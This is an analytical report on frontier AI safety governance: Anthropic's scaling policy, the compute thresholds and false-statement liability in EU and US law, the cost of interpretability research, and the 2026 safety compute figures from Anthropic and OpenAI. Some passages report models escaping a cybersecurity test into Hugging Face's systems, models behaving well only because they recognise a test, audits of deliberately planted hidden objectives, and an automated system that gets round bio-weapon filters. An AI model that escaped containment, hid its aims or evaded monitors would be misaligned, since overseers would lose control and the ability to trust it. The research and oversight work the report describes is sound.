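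Anthropic uses the 81x figure to explain what doubling means, but the figure does not determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has to compare progress in overall capabilities with the rate it would expect, and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also find it plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or compute, caused much of the acceleration. If progress held steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold would not be met. A model can also cross the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The new definition is closer to the danger Anthropic has in mind, AI rapidly improving AI. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because they could at least have compared the old 1,000x figure with public estimates, whereas the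 new test depends largely on Anthropic's judgement.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. The danger depends on every leading developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It added that governments had been slow to act and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited the research organisation RAND's assessment that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promises by making the higher safety levels undemanding, but it thought that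 would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report some critics' complaint that Anthropic had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was. They agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. The early documents support the complaint. In a summary for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic wrote that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful models until safeguards were in place. The first policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that its models could be dangerous because other companies' models already were.

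Anthropic weakened the promise in version 2, again in a footnote. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. In the opening summary of version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The critics are therefore right about how the promise read in 2023 and how most people would have read it later. Anthropic can fairly answer that every version allowed for amendment and that the competitor exception was public for sixteen months before the rewrite.

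Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. They were critical at first, mainly because they thought that without the pause promise Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a costly signal that the company took the danger seriously, and doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They became more positive on closer study. They had never thought a pause likely, and they noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and valued the Risk Reports for covering some internal models and explaining why the company went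 ahead.

Williams and Freund still had doubts about verification, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. OpenAI's framework has had its own exception since April 2025, which allows the company to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

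## Compute thresholds in law and liability for false statements

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to determine which developers have extra safety duties. Their thresholds are fixed amounts of compute, unlike the growth multiples in the early safety frameworks. None of the laws requires a company to spend a particular amount on safety, but they can give legal force to companies' voluntary promises. California can already penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework or making false statements about it, and New York will be able to from January 2027.

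### What happens at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models classified this way must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

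California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler would leave out. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute.

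Every covered developer in California must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The penalties apply only to large developers. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

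New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the act close to California's SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original version used compute to decide which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large ones to file a disclosure statement with the state every two years.

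| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
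| Start date | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The hypothetical model from the first section, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would be well over the European threshold but under the American one. If later refinement added 20%, the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still under the American threshold. The penalties differ even more. A company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

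Once a developer has crossed a fixed threshold, training a model with ten times more compute does not by itself trigger another round of tests, as it could under a rule based on multiples of compute. California and New York require a company to publish assessment results when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and a large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

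### Resources without a number

None of the three laws requires developers to devote a minimum amount of money, staff or compute to safety. New York's law makes large developers share the cost of administering it, but that money pays for the regulator's work, not for safety research.

The EU's Code of Practice (2025) comes closer. Developers can voluntarily sign and follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter, a company's management must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and computational resources. An appendix adds that teams testing models should have enough compute for long runs and repeats. The Code lets the amount of compute depend on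 the risk.

The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are vaguer (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to implementing their safety frameworks, but they gave no figure and did not mention compute. They also promised to publish how they were implementing the commitments, and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted parties such as their home governments. A government could use that promise to ask for compute figures, but it could not require them because the commitments are voluntary.

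The Commission can do more with the Code. It could ask a signatory which managers oversee the allocation, how much compute the testing team requested and how much it received. It would have a strong case if the records showed that testers had cut their work short because the company moved their chips to a product launch. It could not order a company to set aside 20% of its compute for safety, and it would struggle to show that 2% was too little unless it could identify a specific duty the company had failed to carry out as a result. A company can also show compliance with the Act by means other than the Code. The measure covers people who manage the risks of the company's models, so long-term research like the Superalignment team's might not count.

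### When a company breaks its own framework

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Suppose a large developer's framework requires tests after every fourfold increase in training compute, and the company trains a model with five times as much and skips the tests. Before 2026, the main consequence would have been bad publicity. Now California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. The same would apply if the framework reserved a tenth of the company's compute for safety research and the company used less for it.

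SB 53's duty to comply covers only promises in the framework itself. OpenAI announced its 20% pledge in a blog post, and a similar post today would not create that duty. A company can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from removing their compute triggers, though it would have required them to explain the change.

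The $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of compute. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, about 1% of the 42 million used to train the invented model. A company short of chips might find it cheaper to risk a fine than to keep a promise to devote a large share of its compute to safety, although a court could find several violations and the damage to the company's reputation might cost more than the fine.

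Liability for false statements also discourages companies from making precise commitments. A commitment to a specific number is easy to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the number out, and neither state requires one. Both states' laws list ten subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but the company decides what to promise on each. A bill in the New York State Senate would address this by requiring regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

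SB 53 separately prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also applies to statements outside the framework, so it could cover a blog post or a letter to a senator.

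The ban would be easiest to apply to a statement about the past, such as "We used 20% of our compute for safety last quarter," which is true or false once the terms are defined. A promise to use 20% is generally false only if the company did not mean it at the time. OpenAI's 2024 assurance to senators that it would continue to uphold its pledge falls between the two. Even if SB 53 had been in force, OpenAI could have defended several readings of its ambiguous pledge as reasonable. A company that included regular compute reports in its framework would give the Attorney General much more definite claims to test.

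The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could not take its complaint to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

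### Consumers and investors

States can also use consumer-protection law, which covers misleading statements by any kind of business. Florida raised OpenAI's 20% pledge in a consumer-protection suit filed against the company and Altman on 1 June 2026. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI gave the pledged work only 1% to 2% of its computing power. It also quotes a researcher who said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

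The 1% to 2% figure is more specific than anything Kahn's sources reported, but it is weak evidence of a breach. Florida does not say what date the figure applies to or what total it is a percentage of, and what the pledge required depends on both. Florida also places the pledge in 2022, although OpenAI announced it in July 2023. The passage's footnotes lead to an article in The New Yorker, not to company records.

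The remark about old chips matters because a company might report safety researchers' share of its chips rather than their share of its compute. An H100 is about three times as fast as the older A100. If safety researchers had a fifth of a company's chips, all of them A100s, and everyone else used H100s, the researchers would have only about 7% of the compute.

Florida does not list the pledge among the deceptive acts it wants the court to punish. The closest item is a claim that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate. Florida probably left the pledge out because it would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, and few people are likely to have subscribed to ChatGPT because of the size of a research budget. If a state could show this, Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation,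 and there could be many violations.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, also accusing it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. The case is about containing and monitoring AI agents, but the same argument could apply to a company that advertised a safety share and privately ignored it. The claims in both complaints are allegations, not findings.

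Investors may have a better claim than consumers. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in 2026. Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for materially false statements in its registration statement, the document that describes the business to buyers. Investors who sue over that document do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Separate anti-fraud rules cover what a company tells investors elsewhere, but investors who sue under those rules must prove intent or recklessness.

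A false figure for safety compute could well be material to an investor. Compute is one of an AI company's largest costs, and chips reserved for safety research cannot serve customers. If Anthropic overstated by a wide margin the share of its compute used for safety in its registration statement, investors could argue that it had misdescribed how it used its most important resource. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would probably be too vague to support a claim.

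Securities law protects investors' money, not the public's safety. If a company quietly moved chips from safety research to a profitable product, its share price might rise. Shareholders would usually have a loss to sue over only if the price fell when the move became public.

### Who can check the number

In the EU, a developer has to record a model's training compute in its technical documentation and give that documentation to the Commission on request. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information. It can also demand access to a model for testing, but tests of what the model can do would not show how much compute went into training it. Even an honest figure may not show whether a model is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because the Commission allows a 30% error. A model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵.

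The American laws require less. California requires developers to publish a report with each new model, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Each developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test is easier for outsiders to check, at least for a company that publishes its accounts.

New York's disclosure statement covers a company's owners and contact details, but regulators can require further information in it, so they could add training compute without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to correct false information in its statement.

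Employees can also provide evidence of violations. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and California's general whistleblower law protects their colleagues. An employee who saw that a safety team was not getting its promised chips could therefore report it, provided the promise was in the framework.

The Attorney General can also demand records but may struggle to get them. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September 2026 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the state's November lawsuit, OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

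Routine audits would avoid some of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, but the accord is voluntary. California may still change its compute test. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

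### Bills before Congress

Three major federal proposals were pending on 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and regulators might express those limits in terms of compute.

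## Commitments on interpretability research

Developers mostly judge a model's safety by testing how it behaves, but a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Interpretability research offers a second kind of evidence by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A developer that could reliably find any hidden aim inside a model would have a much stronger safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to use. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. One of its four grounds is an alignment assessment, a study of the models' behaviour and tendencies that draws partly on interpretability.

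### Promises without a budget

In July 2023, as part of a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to advance AI safety research, including work on how AI systems reach their decisions. They attached no budget, date or measure of progress to this promise, so a company with a single interpretability researcher could claim to be keeping it.

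The most ambitious goal appears in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan, used to diagnose a disease and then to check whether the treatment is working. But he did not define "reliably" or list the problems that would count, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. In the same essay, he bet that interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which is 2030 at the earliest. The 2027 goal was therefore either a more modest milestone or a target he thought Anthropic would probably miss.

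Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan for alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the steps of a model's computation. The plan is one of the measures Anthropic intends to have in place for models that could automate AI research. The company does not define "meaningfully", and it says in a footnote that its list of measures only summarises plans it has made elsewhere.

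No frontier developer has publicly tied its spending on interpretability to the size of its models or the compute used to train them. The nearest precedent is for testing. Anthropic's first policy included a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. If that meant training compute, it would be 420,000 GPU-hours for the hypothetical model in the first section. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can go out of date, and promised instead to match the effort it would expect from an attacker.

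### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic made its most detailed promise about interpretability in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. It introduced the Roadmap in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and said it would publicly grade its own progress. Anthropic (2026) says public goals should push its departments to coordinate on work that none of them could finish alone. The company can change a goal at any time, but says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it.

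Anthropic included interpretability in a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The full wording is in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic would run alignment assessments that used interpretability to learn something that behavioural tests alone could not show. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were safe, probably by running the assessment on models that its researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic was highly confident of meeting the rest of the assessment goal but only moderately confident of meeting the interpretability parts. It warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the model's release.

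Anthropic published its grade on 19 October. The company reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability research. It said it had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal without marking it as met or missed, saying it wanted to reflect on which alignment goals work best.

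Another grade from the same day was much more precise. Anthropic had aimed to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filter. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one, and Anthropic marked the goal as completed almost three months early. Anthropic graded itself both times, but readers can see what counted as success for the filter goal. For the interpretability goal, the company never said how many misaligned models it would test or how many it should catch.

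Since October the Roadmap has had no dated goal for interpretability, or for alignment in general beyond keeping the constitution up to date. Version 3.4 of the policy, which was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December, still contains the phrase about mechanistic interpretability. That phrase summarises plans made elsewhere, and Anthropic has retired the most specific of them, so it is unclear what the company is now promising. The policy does require Anthropic to discuss changes to the Roadmap and missed goals in its Risk Reports, though that discussion would still be the company's own account. The next report is due by February 2027.

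### What it costs to look inside a model

The best public figures on cost come from Google DeepMind, which has released two large sets of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. At each layer, a model represents a fragment of text as a long list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Gemma 2 9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters. Single numbers rarely mean anything by themselves, because the model packs in more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Researchers train it to minimise

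(error in rebuilding the original list)² + λ × (number of dictionary entries in use)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few entries. Many of the resulting entries, called features, match ideas a person can recognise. Amodei gives the example of a feature for music that expresses discontent.

Training one dictionary takes little compute. A dictionary with 131,072 entries for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, and Google DeepMind trained dictionaries of this size on 8 billion tokens. By the rule in the first section, that takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.01% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Covering the whole model takes much more compute because it requires many dictionaries. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models and in three layers of the 27B model. They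 tried several settings of λ at each place and released more than 2,000 dictionaries.

The researchers put the total compute for their work at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) described it as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used by a larger model that helped teach it. Both figures come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. But the percentage depends heavily on the comparison. The same work comes to about 2.5% of the compute used to train all three Gemma 2 models, mostly because the 27B model took far more compute to train and the researchers covered little of it.

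| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in full | 2B and 9B | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Parameters in the dictionaries | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Data stored | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Compute | About 15% of the 9B model's training | No published total; at least 2% of the 27B model's training, by the estimate below |

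Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement gives the storage and parameter counts for the second set. If each of its trillion parameters was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most dictionary sizes were in the first set, training would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to train Gemma 3 27B. This estimate is probably too low, because the same method underestimates the compute used for the first set.

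The share need not rise as models grow. Covering every layer takes compute in proportion to the number of layers, the width of the model (the length of its list of numbers), the size of the dictionary and the tokens used to train it. Training the model itself takes compute in proportion to the number of layers, the square of the width and its own training tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

interpretability share ∝ (dictionary size × dictionary tokens) ÷ (model width × model tokens)

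If dictionaries stay the same size, training them takes a smaller share of the compute used to train the model as models get wider and train on more text. But larger models probably need larger dictionaries. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Training a dictionary with a billion entries for just one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B would take about 80% as much compute as training the model itself, unless researchers found a method that uses less compute.

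Studying how layers work together takes even more compute. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the compute for a dictionary spanning many layers would naturally grow with the square of the number of layers. Software that skips inactive features made this growth roughly linear, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained dictionaries spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, and covered four layers at a time for the larger ones.

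FLOP counts also omit much of the cost of interpretability research. Lieberum and colleagues saved the models' internal activity to disk because running the model again for each dictionary would have cost at least ten times as much as storing the data for up to 100 days. A pledge measured only in compute would not count 110 petabytes of storage or the work of the researchers who interpret the results.

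### Doubts about whether it will scale

Some researchers doubt that any amount of compute will produce the kind of understanding Amodei described. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, argues that a very large model may be too complex to compress into an explanation a person can grasp. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, its main tool, had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and that it was giving basic research on them a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues still saw uses for them, such as debugging strange behaviour, but were less excited about designing new kinds. They noted that researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of the dictionary of features an autoencoder learns.

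Amodei answers that interpretability can be useful before it is complete, because each advance lets developers diagnose more problems. People also don't have to read millions of features themselves, since an AI system can label them. Anthropic's system cards partly support him, because they show that the company now uses these methods on its most capable models. The support would be stronger if Anthropic reported how often interpretability revealed problems that its other tests missed.

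Nobody is close to fully explaining how a frontier model works, so sceptics of interpretability have the stronger argument on that point. But a safety case only requires a method that finds dangerous flaws often enough that finding none is evidence of their absence. Researchers can measure how often a method succeeds by planting flaws in models and testing whether teams find them.

### A spending floor or a results test

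Anthropic had already run such an exercise by the time of Amodei's essay. One team trained a flaw into a model, and four other teams tried to find out what it was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports that three of the four succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, as a customer would, while the others could examine its internal workings and its training data. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability, but searching the training data also helped, so the exercise cannot show how much interpretability contributed. Measuring that would require giving some teams everything except the interpretability tools.

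A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a team finds all of n planted flaws, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). That minimum is 5% for one out of one, 55% for five out of five, and 86% for twenty out of twenty, so five out of five is just enough to support Amodei's word "most". The exercise should also include some models with no planted flaw, or a team could score perfectly by reporting a flaw every time.

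Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a company that chose which flaws to plant could pick easy ones. Good results would therefore not prove that a method works on accidental flaws, though bad results would be a strong reason not to rely on it. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed such exercises as an open problem for sparse autoencoders, so a company that promised a high pass mark now might be promising something nobody knows how to do.

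A spending floor avoids that difficulty, because a company can promise to fund research without knowing whether it will succeed. It would also protect the research from competition for chips, which Kahn's sources described at OpenAI. For the invented model, a floor of 15% of training compute would give interpretability research 6.3 million GPU-hours, worth about $13 million at $2 an hour.

But the Gemma figures offer little basis for choosing 15%, or any other number, for a frontier model. A company could meet its quota by training thousands of near-identical sparse autoencoders. If Google DeepMind had promised in 2024 to keep using a fixed share of its compute for sparse autoencoders, it would have had to continue even after its researchers concluded that other work was more promising. Some interpretability work also has commercial uses. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to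 win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, any of that work that made models more capable would count as capabilities compute.

The results test is more informative when a developer cites interpretability in a safety case, because the argument depends on what the method can find, not on how much was spent on it. A floor is more useful earlier, when a company wants to show that it is funding research that has not yet produced a reliable method. In 2025, Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to run such checks because it was not yet clear what a law should require. He favoured making them disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. A developer could include in that disclosure its results on planted flaws, both successes and failures.

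## The safety compute figures Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2026

A developer would need to know how much compute it now uses for interpretability, or for safety research in general, before promising a minimum. The first public figures came in August and September 2026. OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covered. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July. The two figures measure different things, and one company could truthfully report both, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as much compute to safety as Anthropic.

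### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September, days after Amodei called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. It was one of three measurements of the pace of AI development. The other two covered how much of the research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also set out its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. Anthropic chose compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

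The estimate covers 13 to 20 July and divides the compute used for safety research by all the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D, which excludes compute that served customers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic called the result conservative because it left out work that made models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

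Both omissions could be large. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for instance, makes it easier to control and easier to sell. If such work took another 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute, the company could have reported 16% for the same research under a looser definition. Counting the classifiers would double the safety compute of the hypothetical company that Dean and Larsen describe.

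Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also recommend counting doubtful work as capabilities work. They want a definition that governments or companies could use to cap capabilities work, and they argue that wrongly including a harmless project does much less damage than letting a real capabilities project escape the cap. This rule makes sense for a cap, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects. The same rule gives only a minimum for how much safety work a company does, and even that minimum depends on whether the projects Anthropic labelled as safety research really had little effect on capabilities.

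### Two accounts of the 12%

News reports disagree about what Anthropic's other compute figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute. IT之家 reported that safety research used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D.

EconoTimes' version fits better with one use Anthropic suggested for the measurement, limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, because enforcing that limit requires knowing the share. If IT之家's version is correct, safety gets 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, twice its 6% share of R&D compute overall. AI-driven research could then take at most half of R&D compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% that safety received in total. The 6% figure is the same in both accounts.

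The 12% is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D work in August. To make that estimate, the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken over each kind of task.

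This method counts tasks without weighting them by the compute they use. A very large training run launched by a person counts as one task, so AI could lead a quarter of the tasks while AI-driven research used only 12% of the compute.

### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI gave its figure on 18 August, while it was dealing with a safety problem. In July, its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, the company got worrying results from its cyber tests of Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as background to stronger safeguards, including wider monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

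OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring applied to the riskiest work, and Constantin reports that the 20% increase in compute applies to that work alone. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

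Monitoring a model takes compute because the monitor is usually another model that has to read its output. The compute needed to run a model is proportional to its parameters, so a monitor with a fifth as many parameters as the monitored model would add about 20% if it read every token once. OpenAI could also have reached 20% in other ways, such as with a larger monitor that reads only part of the output.

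Constantin describes the 20% as overhead, not as a level OpenAI promised to maintain. It would make a poor promise because the overhead would fall to 10% whether OpenAI found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute or switched to a monitor half the size that missed more misbehaviour. A more useful commitment would state which work OpenAI will monitor and how reliably its monitors must catch problems.

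The number is also unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which was for research.

### Why the two figures cannot be compared

An overhead is not a share of the total. If the monitored work takes 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, the total is 120 units, and monitoring takes 16.7% of it. That percentage applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. If that work makes up a fraction c of all the company's compute apart from the monitoring itself, then

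monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

This comes to 2.0% if OpenAI monitors 10% of its other compute, 5.7% if it monitors 30%, and 10.7% if it monitors 60%. The overhead figure doesn't show which of these is closest.

Anthropic's 6% requires a different conversion because it is a share of R&D compute. If R&D takes an assumed 60% of the company's total compute, safety research gets 3.6% of that total, or 2.4% if R&D takes 40%. Under the 60% assumption, OpenAI would have to monitor more than about 19% of its other compute for monitoring to take a larger share of its total compute than safety research takes of Anthropic's.

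A hypothetical company has 1,000 units of compute. It uses 360 units to serve customers and 600 for R&D, of which 36 go to safety research. It uses the remaining 40 to monitor 200 units of risky training. The company would report 6% by Anthropic's method (36 divided by 600) and 20% by OpenAI's (40 divided by 200). Yet safety research and monitoring use nearly equal shares of its total compute, at 3.6% and 4%.

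| | Anthropic's 6% | OpenAI's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Safety research | Running safety monitors |
| What it is a percentage of | All AI R&D compute | The monitored work, before adding the monitors |
| Safety compute outside the figure | Mixed safety and capabilities work, safety classifiers | Safety research |
| Share of all compute | 3.6% if R&D takes 60% | 5.7% if OpenAI monitors 30% of its other compute |

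Even if the figures were measured against the same total, they would describe different activities. Monitors limit the damage existing models can do, while much safety research is meant to make later models safer. A company could run excellent monitors and do almost no safety research, or the reverse.

Anthropic also monitors its agents. One system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August, according to IT之家, the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious to people. These numbers roughly indicate the scale of Anthropic's monitoring, but they can't be converted into an overhead to compare with OpenAI's.

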